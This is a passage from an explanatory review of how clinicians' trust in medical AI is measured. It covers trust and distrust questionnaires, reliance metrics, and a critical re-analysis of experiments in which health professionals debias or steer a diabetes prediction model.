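| CFI | 0.95 or higher | 0.887 | 0.952 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or lower | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| RMSEA | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |

The one-factor model failed on all three indices. The two-factor model fitted much better but still missed the RMSEA target. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to average the seven trust items and the five distrust items separately, without reverse-scoring the distrust items. They cite two earlier studies that found the same split, by Spain and colleagues on automation and by Perrig and colleagues on an AI that estimated property values.

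McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, with wariness linked to both, but they still recommend a single score. They reason that the high internal consistency of the 12 items (alpha = 0.94) suggests the items measure a similar construct. This argument is weak, because even the questionnaire that mixed trust with workload had an alpha of 0.82. Their better argument is that trust and distrust may both belong to a broader factor. Two measures that correlate at −0.70 have a lot in common, so a single score will often rank people much as the trust items alone would.

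The overall score can still hide important differences. Suppose a nurse who has just met the diabetes model answers 2 to every item because she has little reason either to trust or to distrust it. Reversing her answers to the distrust items gives her an overall score of (14 + 30) ÷ 12, or 3.67. A doctor who knows the model well trusts its predictions for middle-aged patients but strongly distrusts them for young ones. He averages 4.43 on the trust items and 5.40 on the distrust items before reversal, so his overall score is (31 + 13) ÷ 12, also 3.67. The score doesn't show that the nurse needs experience with the model or that the doctor has a specific complaint that someone should investigate.

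### Do positive and negative wording shift the scores?

The two factors could result from how the items are worded. All the trust items on the scale are favourable to the system, and all the distrust items are unfavourable. Some people misread or skim unfavourable statements, or tend to agree with any statement. Any of these habits could make the five distrust items correlate more with one another than with the trust items, even if trust and distrust were one dimension. Both Scharowski and colleagues and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

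Scharowski and colleagues reply that theorists had reasons to separate trust from distrust long before these analyses. They also found that positive emotions correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while negative emotions correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, the two correlations for each type of emotion should have been about the same size. But the emotion questionnaire lists pleasant and unpleasant feelings separately, so the same answering habits could explain part of the pattern.

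TAIGHA has the same problem. A two-factor model fitted better than a one-factor model, but all five trust items are favourable and all five distrust items are unfavourable. A better test would mix the wording within each concept, for example by adding "I lack confidence in the AI" as a trust item and checking whether people answer it like the other trust items or like the distrust items. Until then, it is safer to report trust and distrust separately than to conclude that they are different states of mind.

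Wording also affects the level of a score. A tired clinician who ticks 5 for every item gets 5.00 on the short form, which has only favourable items, but (35 + 15) ÷ 12, or 4.17, on the full scale, because its reversed items pull the average towards the middle. Kopka and colleagues cite earlier research in which the full scale, too, tended to produce overly positive answers. A constant tendency of this kind would raise scores both before and after a debiasing session and leave the difference between them largely intact, but it makes a single average, such as "4.8 out of 7", much harder to interpret.

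### Do the items ask about the system or the person?

If trust is an attitude, it belongs to the clinician, but many questionnaire items are about the system. On the Trust in Automation Scale, seven of the 12 statements describe the system, for example as dependable or deceptive. Four describe the respondent's own suspicion, wariness, confidence and trust, and the last is about familiarity. With the negative statements reverse-scored, the family doctor whose answers appeared earlier averages 5.14 on the seven statements about the system and 4.25 on the four about herself, so she thinks somewhat better of the model than of depending on it.

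Kopka and colleagues, drawing on work by Schlicker and colleagues, argue that most existing scales measure perceived trustworthiness, which is a judgement of the system. They wrote TAIGHA's items about the person's own expectations and feelings, and they think this is why TAIGHA predicted behaviour better than the older scale. Wong and colleagues make a similar distinction between judging that a system is trustworthy and deciding to trust it.

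The objection is fair but easy to overstate. In Lee and See's account, attitudes grow out of beliefs, so a clinician's beliefs about a system are good evidence of her attitude to it. TAIGHA also differs from the older Trust in Automation Scale in other ways. It asks about one piece of advice rather than a whole system, and several of its items mention following or relying on the advice, which brings them close to the behaviour they are supposed to predict. Any of these differences could explain the better prediction, and the study wasn't designed to separate them.

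### Does a scale tested on the public work for clinicians?

The Scharowski, McGrath and Kopka studies all recruited members of the public through Prolific. Scharowski and colleagues say that medical diagnosis still needs a separate study. Clinicians may read the same words differently than the public does. For example, the Trust in Automation Scale includes the statement that the system's action will have a harmful outcome. An intensive care doctor, who knows that any tool can harm a patient, might answer 4 where an equally trusting person with no medical training answers 2. That difference alone would lower the doctor's overall score by 0.17.

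The missing check is called a test of measurement invariance. Researchers examine whether the items form the same factors in both groups, then whether each item has the same loading in both, and then whether people with the same underlying level of trust give the same answers on average. Without the last of these, a difference in average scores could arise because the groups read the questions differently. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports such a test of another trust scale across national groups and genders. The scale held up well enough to use in all of them, although it missed a strict criterion about how widely scores varied within each group.

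A similar comparison of clinicians with the public would need many clinicians. Scharowski and colleagues aimed for at least 700 responses for each of their four combinations of system and performance, while many experiments with clinicians have a few dozen participants. The alpha that Liu and colleagues obtained from 550 nurses is encouraging, but shows only that the nurses answered consistently.

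Clinicians may also need to know which patients a question is about. The clinicians surveyed by Darla and colleagues were much more willing to trust AI for stable patients than for critically ill ones. Two nurses with identical attitudes could therefore respond differently to "the system is dependable" if they have different patients in mind. These problems matter less when researchers compare the same clinicians before and after an intervention, since each person probably reads the questions similarly both times, but they matter a great deal if a hospital compares its nurses' average with a figure from the public.

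### What is lost when researchers shorten or reword a scale?

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that in more than half of all publications, researchers modify the validated questionnaires they use, for example by changing "the system" to "the artificial intelligence". Even a change of name can affect how people rate a technology. Scharowski and colleagues also replaced "system" with "AI", but then tested the modified questionnaire, which researchers rarely do.

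McGrath and colleagues tested their three-item short form on new participants. They randomly gave each person either the full scale or the short form, and varied how well a phone-plan assistant performed or how honestly it behaved.

| What varied | Scale | Average, bad assistant | Average, good assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Full | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.60 |
| Performance | Short | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.56 |
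| Honesty | Full | 3.19 | 4.79 | 1.60 |
| Honesty | Short | 2.92 | 5.30 | 2.38 |

Both the full scale and the short form detected the change in the assistant, and the short form did so even for honesty, which none of its items mentions. But the same change produced a difference about 50% to 60% larger on the short form. A one-point rise on the short form is therefore not equivalent to a one-point rise on the full scale, even though both run from 1 to 7.

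Factor analysis also can't test whether three items share a single factor, because they have only three correlations and a one-factor model with three loadings will normally reproduce them exactly. Choudhury and colleagues' questions about trust, transparency and likelihood of acting had alphas between 0.87 and 0.96 across the 21 patients. The clinicians answered the three questions similarly, but the questions could measure either one attitude or three things that usually go together.

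### Agreement, switching and appropriate reliance

If trust influences reliance, trust scores should be somewhat related to what people do. How strong that relationship appears depends on how researchers measure reliance. In the ten invented cases below, a doctor first judges on her own whether a patient will develop diabetes, then sees the model's prediction and judges again. The model is wrong three times, more often than its usual accuracy would suggest.

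| Case | Outcome | Doctor's first decision | Model's advice | Doctor's final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | No | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 9 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agreement rate is the share of all cases in which the final decision matches the advice. The doctor's final decision differs from the advice only in case 6, so her agreement rate is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%.

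The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements with the advice in which the person then changed their decision to match it. The doctor disagreed at first in cases 4 to 8 and switched in all but case 6, so her switch rate is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%.

Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. The doctor followed the model in six of the seven cases where it was right and rejected it in none of the three where it was wrong, so her rate of appropriate reliance is (6 + 0) ÷ 10, or 60%. If we count only the five cases where she and the model initially disagreed, the rate is (2 + 0) ÷ 5, or 40%.

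The clinician agreed with the model 90% of the time, but her final decisions were no more accurate than her first ones, with six correct each time. For yes-or-no decisions, the rate of appropriate reliance over all cases always equals the accuracy of the final decisions, so it helps to report cases where the model's advice was right separately from cases where it was wrong.

Agreement is the weakest of these measures. In cases 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10 the doctor would have made the same decision without the model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also objects that agreement may just mean the person and the AI happened to reach the same answer. In *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System*, Rong, Castner and colleagues (2022) asked five radiology professionals to review six chest X-rays each. The professionals agreed with the model's diagnosis 46.4% of the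 time, and their trust score was 3.2 out of 5. This is weak evidence of undertrust, even though the model was right for 74.1% of images in testing. The researchers did not record the professionals' own diagnoses before showing them the model's, so nobody can tell how often the model changed their minds, and five people are far too few to generalise from.

In Choudhury and colleagues' study, nurses and physicians accepted 568 of 680 correct recommendations and rejected 374 of 748 wrong ones, which gives an appropriate reliance rate of 942 ÷ 1,428, or 66%. Accepting every recommendation would have given 48%. The rejections include 50 cases in which the clinician recorded no decision, but leaving these out raises the rate only to 67%. After adjustment for other factors, average trust on the seven-point scale was 0.77 points lower for wrong advice than for correct advice, so the trust scores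 contained some information about which advice was wrong.

### How well do trust scores predict behaviour?

Kopka and colleagues measured reliance by whether participants who first made a different choice from the AI then switched to its advice. Of their 385 participants, 146 first chose differently. Among these, switching correlated at 0.35 with TAIGHA's trust score (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.49) and at 0.24 with the Trust in Automation Scale (0.09 to 0.39). The intervals overlap so much that TAIGHA's advantage is uncertain. Switching correlated at only 0.07 with a questionnaire on people's general tendency to trust technology.

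A correlation of 0.35 between trust and switching is moderate. Differences in trust scores account for about 12% of the variation in who switched (0.35 squared is about 0.12). If 100 people had high trust, 100 had low trust, and half of the 200 switched, this correlation would mean that about 68 of the high-trust group switched, compared with about 32 of the low-trust group. That difference is useful for comparing groups, but predictions about individuals based on their scores would be wrong about a third of the time.

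A modest correlation doesn't prove that the questionnaire is bad. Each person made only one decision, which is a crude measure of how far they tend to rely on an AI. Someone may also trust the advice but go to the emergency department anyway to be safe. On the other hand, participants filled in the questionnaire after their second choice, and those who had just followed the AI may have reported more trust to be consistent with what they had done, which would make the correlation too high. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) avoids this problem by pairing each decision with the trust that people reported at the end of the previous one.

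Trust scores predict other questionnaire answers much better than they predict behaviour. In McGrath and colleagues' first two studies, statistical models that included the trust score explained between 70% and 88% of the variation in people's stated intention to follow the AI. The same scale's correlation with switching was 0.24, which means it explained about 6% of the variation in switching. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different tasks. People who rate a system favourably also tend to say in the same questionnaire that they would use it, so a study that validates a trust scale only against intentions has not shown that the scale predicts what clinicians do.

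A correlation can also depend on how researchers group people. *Show me the evidence* (2026), on AI-assisted fact-checking, reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI's recommendation across all participants. But the correlation between trust and agreement was negative, from −0.17 to −0.35, within each of the three groups, which saw different explanations or none. Both results can be true only if the groups differed greatly, in which case readers can infer little about individuals from the overall correlation.

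Research on clinicians' trust in AI has relied heavily on self-reports. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, covers studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 57 measured trust, some with more than one method.

| How the study measured trust | Studies, out of 57 |
|---|---|
| Self-report, mostly survey items | 41 |
| Interviews, focus groups and other qualitative methods | 19 |
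| Behaviour, such as overriding the AI or changing a decision | 17 |
| Calibration, such as whether trust matched correct advice | 6 |

Even these 41 studies did not all measure trust as an attitude, because the self-report category also includes willingness to use a tool and its perceived accuracy. In 28 of the 57 studies, clinicians reported more trust, more confidence or more willingness to adopt the AI. The reviewers warn against reading such increases as evidence of well-calibrated reliance. They judged trust to be appropriately aligned with the AI's competence in 11 studies, but only six studies used a calibration measure, so some of those judgments must rest on indirect evidence such as better diagnostic accuracy.

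## What do clinicians do when they help to debias a model?

Trust questionnaires usually ask clinicians about a finished tool, but in a few experiments clinicians have also changed the tool by editing its training data. In *Explanatory Debiasing*, Bhattacharya and colleagues asked 35 health professionals to reduce representation bias in the data used to train the researchers' diabetes model, which had 93% accuracy. Twelve were physicians, 12 were nurses, and the other 11 were paramedics, medical assistants and medical researchers. They joined online through Prolific and passed a screening questionnaire about diabetes, but the researchers did not check their licences. After watching tutorial videos, they had up to 30 minutes to work on the data.

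### Representation rate and coverage

The participants aimed to raise two scores without making the model less accurate or the data worse in other ways. The first, a group's representation rate, is its number of records divided by the number in the largest group for the same variable. The second depends on coverage, the minimum number of records that every group should have. Developers usually set this minimum after checking how much data the model needs to learn real patterns instead of memorising individual records.

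Bhattacharya and colleagues illustrate both ideas with 900 patients whose condition is mild, moderate or severe, and a coverage threshold of 200.

| Severity | Records | Representation rate | Reaches 200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 500 ÷ 500 = 1.0 | Yes |
| Moderate | 150 | 150 ÷ 500 = 0.3 | No |
| Severe | 250 | 250 ÷ 500 = 0.5 | Yes |

The moderate group needs 50 more records to reach the threshold. Raising every representation rate to 1.0 would take 350 more moderate records and 250 more severe ones. The tool also shows an overall coverage rate, presumably the share of groups that reach the threshold, though the paper gives no formula for it.

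Both measures only count records. If a developer added 50 copies of one moderate patient's record, the moderate group would reach the threshold and its representation rate would rise to 0.4, but the model would learn nothing about other moderate patients.

They also cover only one variable at a time. Suppose a dataset has 200 women and 200 men, and 200 of these 400 people are over 60. Every representation rate for sex and age is 1.0, even if the dataset contains 190 older men and only 10 older women. Several participants noticed this limitation and asked for a way to see the bias for specific kinds of patient. One also doubted that every category should be the same size, and wanted to choose the categories where balance mattered.

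### A session with the debiasing tool

When patients are missing from the training data, the best remedy is to collect records from more of them. Where that is impractical, developers often use data augmentation, which means adding artificial records. These records can describe patients who could not exist, and a clinician is well placed to spot them.

If the family doctor takes part, she starts by exploring the training data. For each of the 17 variables, the tool shows the number of records in each group, the representation and coverage rates, and the model's accuracy for each group. It highlights the groups with the lowest scores. She might find that the data include few patients under 30 and that the model is less accurate for them.

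Next she chooses which records to generate. She can set conditions on several variables at once rather than take a random selection. *Representation Debiasing of Generated Data Involving Domain Experts* (2024), which presents an earlier design of the tool, gives the example of requesting 50 diabetic patients aged 50 to 60 with high cholesterol and high blood pressure. A warning appears if she requests far more records than a very small group can support.

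The tool generates the records with CTGAN (conditional tabular generative adversarial network), a program made of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into artificial patient records, and the discriminator classifies records as real or artificial. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them, until the artificial records closely resemble the real ones. "Conditional" means that a user can request records from a particular category, such as smokers. CTGAN reproduces statistical patterns without checking whether they make medical sense. If the data include only 20 real patients from a group, CTGAN can learn what is distinctive about that group only from those 20.

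The new records appear in a table, together with the existing model's prediction for each one and its confidence in that prediction. The doctor can delete a record, or change a value and watch how the prediction responds. One participant described finding records that combined a very low body mass index with very high systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading. With invented figures, such a record and its correction might look like this:

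| | Generated record | Corrected record |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 16 | 16 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 185 | 110 |

The participant reasoned that patients with a low body mass index generally have low blood pressure. That is a reasonable rule, but some underweight people have high blood pressure, so the correction could remove an unusual but real kind of patient from the data. Outright contradictions are safer to correct. Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example of a record that lists a high obesity level but an underweight body mass index (below 18).

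The tool also estimates how accurate the existing model is on the new records. This estimate helps the doctor find bad records, but it can also mislead her. A wrong prediction may mean that the record is implausible, or that the model has not learned about that kind of patient. If she edits records until the existing model predicts them correctly, she may remove the information that could have improved it.

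Before the tool retrains the model, it shows her a warning that her choices may have introduced bias, for instance because she requested the kinds of patient she knows best and neglected others. Charts show how the new records would change the training data. She can undo her edits, discard the new records or continue. If she continues, the tool adds the new records to the original ones, retrains the model and displays the change in accuracy. She can repeat the process until her time runs out.

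### Manual and automated steering

The same research group had already let clinicians change a diabetes model for a different purpose. In data steering, a clinician edits the training data, usually to make the model more accurate, and the software retrains the model on the edited version. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) offered clinicians two ways to do this, using public data on 768 women from the Pima people, a Native American group.

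In manual steering, the clinician chooses which variables the model uses and sets an upper and lower limit for each with sliders. She might drop diastolic blood pressure because she thinks it is a weak predictor of diabetes, or raise its lower limit to remove records with a value of zero, which is impossible in a living patient.

In automated steering, the software searches for problems such as extreme values, closely correlated variables, or far fewer patients with diabetes than without it. It describes each problem, estimates its effect on the quality of the data, and shows charts of the data before and after correction. The clinician chooses which corrections to apply but cannot change how they work. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2024), in *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI*, describe this as a trade-off in which the clinician gives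 up some control to save effort.

| | Debiasing tool | Manual steering | Automated steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the clinician does** | Requests artificial records for chosen groups, then edits or deletes them | Drops variables and sets limits on their values | Approves corrections that the software proposes |
| **Can it add records?** | Yes | No | Yes, to balance patients with and without diabetes |
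| **Can she edit one patient's record?** | Yes, if it is artificial | No | No |
| **Goal in the experiments** | Better representation with no loss of accuracy or data quality | Highest accuracy | Highest accuracy |

Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, compared manual and automated steering. They randomly assigned 37 health professionals to each and gave them ten minutes to make the model as accurate as possible. In the manual group, 84% raised its accuracy, compared with 67% in the automated group. Participants could retrain the model several times, and on average 71% of attempts in the manual group improved it, compared with 51% in the automated group. Manual steering took significantly more clicks, and some participants became sceptical when their changes made the model worse.

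The explanations participants saw also affected the results. In the *EXMOS* experiment, all participants could use both kinds of steering, but some saw explanations of the training data, some saw explanations of the model, and some saw both. Of the 18 who saw both, 16 raised the model's accuracy. The paper reports success rates of 59.25% for the 25 people who saw only data explanations and 40% for the 27 who saw only model explanations. Those percentages are impossible for groups of those sizes, but they match 16 of 27 and 10 of 25. Bhattacharya and colleagues may have switched the two groups, so it is unclear which type of explanation was more useful on its own.

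Steering can make representation bias worse. *EXMOS* gives the example of a clinician who excludes patients over 80 from the training data. The model might become more accurate overall, but it would have no patients over 80 to learn from. Steering also cannot add patients the dataset never included, such as men in a dataset of only women.

### What happened to the model

In the debiasing experiment, 24 of the 35 participants made the model more accurate, by an average of 2.1%, and the other 11 left its accuracy unchanged. Participants saw the accuracy after each round of retraining and could try again, so some earlier attempts may have lowered it.

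Representation improved for 31 participants and got worse for none. On average, the representation rate rose by about 4% and the coverage rate by about 6%. These gains are modest, since a participant could raise both rates just by adding records. Physicians improved the representation rate more than the other participants did, and they paid more attention to diagnostic measures, such as blood glucose, when choosing which records to generate. Participants with over five years' experience with diabetes patients improved both rates more than those with less. The accuracy of the final models did not differ significantly by profession or experience.

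To see what clinicians added, Bhattacharya and colleagues also ran an automatic search that tried different settings for generating records and looked for the highest representation and coverage rates. Nobody edited the results. The resulting model was 93.8% accurate. The paper puts the participants' average 1.3 percentage points higher, but that lead seems to fit only the 24 who improved the model, by an average of 2.1 points, from 93% to 95.1%. Including the 11 who made no difference, the average gain would be about 1.4 points (24 × 2.1 ÷ 35). The participants' average accuracy would then be about 94.4%, only about 0.6 points above the automatic search.

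Even this smaller lead may not come from medical knowledge. The search was designed only to improve representation, while the participants also had to protect accuracy and could see how each attempt affected it. People with no medical training using the same tool would have been a more informative comparison.

The participants' edits are better evidence that medical knowledge helped. Those who raised accuracy made over 28% more edits to diagnostic measures than those who did not, which suggests that CTGAN made important mistakes there and that some clinicians caught them. The paper also reports that both groups made a similar number of edits overall, but it gives a Mann-Whitney U of 11 for this comparison. With groups of 24 and 11 people, U should be close to 132 if there is no difference, so the successful participants may simply have edited more.

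Some participants generated more records than anyone could check. A few generated over 50,000, more than 11 times the size of the original dataset. To read them all in 30 minutes, a participant would have to read about 28 a second. The existing model was also less accurate on new records when participants requested more of them than there were real records in the groups they had selected. These batches contained many outliers (extreme values) and needed more correction. Participants asked for software to flag suspicious records, and Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend a strict upper limit on how many records a user can generate.

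### Why the data quality score fell

The tool also gives the training data an overall quality score. The score gives equal weight to outliers, redundant records, correlated variables, skewed distributions and an imbalance between patients with and without diabetes. It does not include representation.

Although the data contained fewer outliers after debiasing, the average score fell significantly, mainly because the variables became more strongly correlated. Stronger correlation lowers the score because correlated variables give a model some of the same information twice.

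Bhattacharya and colleagues argue that the stronger correlations made the data more realistic. In patients with diabetes, a high body mass index and high blood pressure often go together. When participants corrected records that broke this pattern, the correlation grew and the quality score fell, even though the records had become more realistic.

This explanation fits the participants' written comments, but the participants could also have made the artificial patients too typical. Each time someone lowers a thin patient's blood pressure, the correlation between weight and blood pressure grows, whether or not such patients exist. Researchers would need to compare the edited records with real patients from the same groups to decide between these explanations, and the paper reports no such comparison.

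### Did the model improve for under-represented patients?

Balanced counts do not guarantee that a model is equally accurate for every group. The artificial records may be wrong in ways that nobody notices. The disease may be harder to predict in one group, or the dataset may lack a variable that matters for that group.

A rise in overall accuracy also does not show whether the model has become less biased. In the earlier invented example of 900 younger and 100 older patients, two very different changes could raise the model's overall accuracy from 93% to 95%.

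| | Younger patients (900) | Older patients (100) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before debiasing** | 855 correct (95%) | 75 correct (75%) | 930 correct (93%) |
| **Only younger patients benefit** | 875 correct (97%) | 75 correct (75%) | 950 correct (95%) |
| **Only older patients benefit** | 855 correct (95%) | 95 correct (95%) | 950 correct (95%) |

In the second row, debiasing has widened the gap it was meant to close. The paper doesn't report accuracy for separate patient groups after retraining, so readers cannot tell which row is closer to what happened. The omission is surprising because the tool displays the model's accuracy for each group. Participants with higher representation rates tended to have more accurate models, but the correlation was only 0.35, and it was with overall accuracy rather than accuracy for each group.

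The paper does not describe the test data either, and leaves the details of how the researchers trained the model to a supplement. If they had tested the model on a fifth of the 4,303 records, about 860 patients, a gain of 2.1 percentage points would mean about 18 more correct predictions. A group that made up 5% of the patients would have only about 43 people in the test set, too few to measure the model's accuracy for that group precisely.

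Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend a final test on separate, untouched records. But in *EXMOS*, participants saw the model's accuracy on the test set and tried to maximise it. If the debiasing tool worked the same way, participants could have kept whichever version of the model happened to suit those records, and part of the gain might disappear with new patients.

Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness*, report that artificial health records can make models fairer. *Bt-GAN* (2024), which presents a method for generating fairer health data, notes that a generative model can also introduce its own biases.

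Artificial records also cannot make up for people missing from the original study. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite a study of Chinese adults as the source of their dataset. CTGAN can generate more records of young or underweight patients like those in the study, but it has no data on how diabetes develops in other populations.

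## Does trust rise after clinicians help to debias a model?

Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked the 35 participants in their debiasing experiment how much they trusted the AI system before and after the task. The average trust score rose by about 2 points, or 7%. The experiment had no control group, so something other than the debiasing could have caused the rise. Trust did not change significantly in one of the researchers' two steering experiments, and they measured it only at the end of the other.

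### The rise in the debiasing experiment

Participants first watched tutorial videos that explained representation bias, how it affects prediction models and how to use each part of the tool. They then answered a trust questionnaire adapted from the Trust in Automation Scale, worked on the data and answered the questionnaire again.

The size of a 2-point rise is hard to judge because the paper lists the scale's items only in a supplement. If 2 points is 7% of the first score, that score was about 29. On the full 12-item scale, where totals run from 12 to 84, the average answer would then be 2.4 out of 7, which would mean strong distrust. The researchers more likely used fewer items. With six, for example, the average answer would have risen from about 4.8 to 5.2.

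Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the change with a paired t-test. The test statistic, t, is the average change divided by its standard error, which measures how much that average would vary between samples of participants. They report a t of −2.47, which is negative because they subtracted the later score from the earlier one, and a p-value of .009.

That p-value fits a one-sided test, which counts only a rise as evidence. A two-sided test also allows for a fall and gives a p-value of about .019, which is still below .05. Researchers can justify a one-sided test if they predicted the direction beforehand and would have treated a fall as no result. But the paper's research question was how involvement in debiasing influences trust, without a predicted direction, so the two-sided figure is better.

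Dividing the t-value of 2.47 by the square root of 35 gives a standardised change of 0.42, so the average rise in trust was 0.42 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. That standard deviation was therefore about 4.8 points. If the changes followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of participants trusted the system more afterwards and about a third trusted it less.

The 95% confidence interval for the average rise is roughly 0.35 to 3.65 points, or about 1% to 13% of the first score. The true average rise could therefore be too small to matter in practice, or almost twice the reported average.

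### Whose trust rose?

Bhattacharya and colleagues also tested the change separately for each profession and each level of experience with diabetes patients. The reported p-values for these groups are also consistent with one-sided tests. The two-sided p-values below are recalculated from the reported t-values.

| Group | People | Trust | Size of t | Reported p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
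| Physicians | 12 | Rose | 2.17 | .026 | .053 |
| Nurses | 12 | Rose | 2.08 | .030 | .06 |
| Other health workers | 11 | Fell | 0.68 | .745 | .51 |
| More than 5 years' experience | 9 | Rose | 3.97 | .002 | .004 |
| 3 to 5 years | 11 | Rose | 1.24 | .121 | .24 |
| Less than 3 years | 15 | Fell | 2.04 | .97 | .06 |

The paper describes the rises in trust among physicians and nurses as significant, but both p-values are slightly above .05 in a two-sided test. With only 12 people in each group, this is weak evidence for or against a rise.

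The p-value of .97 for the least experienced participants suggests that their trust fell rather than stayed the same, because a one-sided test for a rise gives a value close to 1 when scores have clearly gone down. In a two-sided test, the evidence for this fall is about as strong as the evidence for the rise among nurses. The paper's text mentions the rise among the most experienced participants but not this fall.

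Trust among the least experienced participants probably fell only slightly. A t-value depends on both the size and the consistency of a change, so a small drop shared by most of a group can produce a t of 2. The figures for the three experience levels fit an overall rise of 2 points only if the least experienced group's average fell by less than a point. They also imply that the nine most experienced participants, about a quarter of the sample, accounted for more than half of the total rise.

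The difference between the most and least experienced is probably not due to chance. Bhattacharya and colleagues do not report a direct comparison, but their figures give a t of about 4 for it. The rise among the nine would also remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which guards against chance findings by dividing .05 by the number of tests. They ran nine tests, including three for groups formed by tested understanding, so the corrected threshold is about .0056, which no other group meets.

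One possible reason is that experienced clinicians did better at the task. Across all participants, trust correlated with the representation rate (r = 0.40, p = .016). Perhaps participants came to trust the system because they had made its data more balanced. But the tool also displayed these rates, so they may simply have responded to a good score. Participants' confidence in their knowledge of diabetes could also have contributed to both the better results and the higher trust.

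### What a before-and-after comparison cannot exclude

A before-and-after comparison shows that scores changed but not why. In the debiasing experiment, participants reduced bias between the two questionnaires, but they also spent half an hour with unfamiliar software, studied charts of the training data and watched the model's accuracy.

Familiarity alone could raise the score. Bhattacharya and colleagues say their trust questionnaire covers familiarity with the system, among other things. If the questionnaire kept the original familiarity item, an average rise of 2 points on that item would account for the whole result, even if nobody's opinion of the model improved.

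Participants may also have wanted to please the researchers. They were paid, knew the task was meant to improve the AI, and answered the same trust questions before and after it. Someone who guesses a study's purpose may rate their trust slightly higher the second time without noticing.

The accuracy display is another possible cause of the rise in trust, since most participants saw the model's accuracy increase. One participant wrote that generating and validating data increased their trust "because it shows the quality and the model accuracy on the new data". If the display was responsible, participants might have gained just as much trust by watching an engineer improve the model.

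The tutorial could also have affected the result by lowering the first score. Participants gave that rating just after watching videos about how representation bias harms prediction models. Some may have rated the system lower because of a problem they then spent half an hour fixing. If so, the later score could partly reflect a return to the trust they would have reported before the videos.

A control group would help to separate these explanations. Another 35 clinicians could have watched the same videos and explored the same charts for 30 minutes without changing any data. If their trust had also risen by 2 points, the editing would have added nothing. If it had risen by half a point, the editing and its results would account for about 1.5 points.

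Other studies show that clinicians' attitudes can change considerably when they use an AI without correcting it.

| Study | What clinicians rated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Tool to Teammate* | Openness to AI for complex clinical reasoning | 91% agreed | 99% agreed |
| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* | Radiographers' trust, from 0 to 5 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* | Student radiographers' trust, from 0 to 5 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
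| *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* | Comfort with using such AI in practice, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 3.50 |

In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of two ways of working with a diagnostic AI, clinicians became more open to AI after trying the tool (p = .011). Openness is closer to acceptance than to trust, but the result suggests that hands-on use alone can improve clinicians' attitudes to AI.

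Trust fell in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where radiographers and students first rated their trust before seeing any of the AI's output. They then looked at images with the AI's verdicts and heatmaps (coloured overlays on the image). Six of the 40 radiographers and 10 of the 54 students gave no final rating. The missing ratings can't explain the fall, because even if they had all been the maximum score of 5, the final averages would have been only about 3.5 for radiographers and 3.7 for students.

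*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* asked clinicians to estimate the gestational age of a fetus from scans, with a model's help at some stages. Afterwards, the clinicians were less comfortable with the idea of using such models in their own practice (p = .046).

How trust changes with familiarity probably depends on how high it starts. People who rate an AI before seeing it can only report what they expect, and the radiographers and students began with high expectations. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* also describes studies in which clinicians' trust dropped sharply after they saw an AI make errors, even though its performance stayed within the expected range. Five of the 57 studies that measured trust found neutral or mixed effects. A researcher therefore can't assume that trust would have stayed the same without the debiasing, or correct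 for familiarity by subtracting a standard amount.

### Trust after manual and automated steering

Bhattacharya and colleagues ran a randomised comparison of manual and automated steering, and gave participants the Trust in Automation Scale before and after the ten-minute task.

Trust rose slightly in both the manual and automated steering groups, but neither change was significant (p = .79 and .40, respectively). The change also did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .896). If you picked one person at random from each group, the chance that the manual participant's trust had changed more favourably would be very close to 50%.

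Participants were randomly assigned to manual or automated steering, so familiarity and a wish to please should have affected both groups about equally. The comparison is therefore good evidence that manual control did not raise trust much more than automated control, at least within ten minutes. It cannot show whether steering itself affects trust, because everyone steered the model.

The paper's abstract describes manual steering as "maintaining trust". That is fair, since scores did not fall significantly, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest change. If steering had produced a standardised rise of 0.42, as in the debiasing experiment, each group of 37 would have had about a 70% chance of showing a significant result, and the chance that neither group would show one is about 9%. A rise of that size is therefore unlikely but possible, and a rise half as large could easily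 have gone undetected.

Participants whose models ended up more accurate did not clearly trust them more. The correlation between a model's final accuracy and the participant's trust was 0.21 in the manual group and 0.05 in the automated group, and neither was statistically significant. This is some evidence against the idea that people trust a model more when they see its accuracy rise, although a weak relationship would be hard to detect with 37 people in each group.

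### Trust in *EXMOS*

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya and colleagues randomly assigned participants to dashboards that explained the training data, the model or both. The researchers asked about trust only after the 15-minute steering task, on a seven-point scale based on Cahour and Forzy's items.

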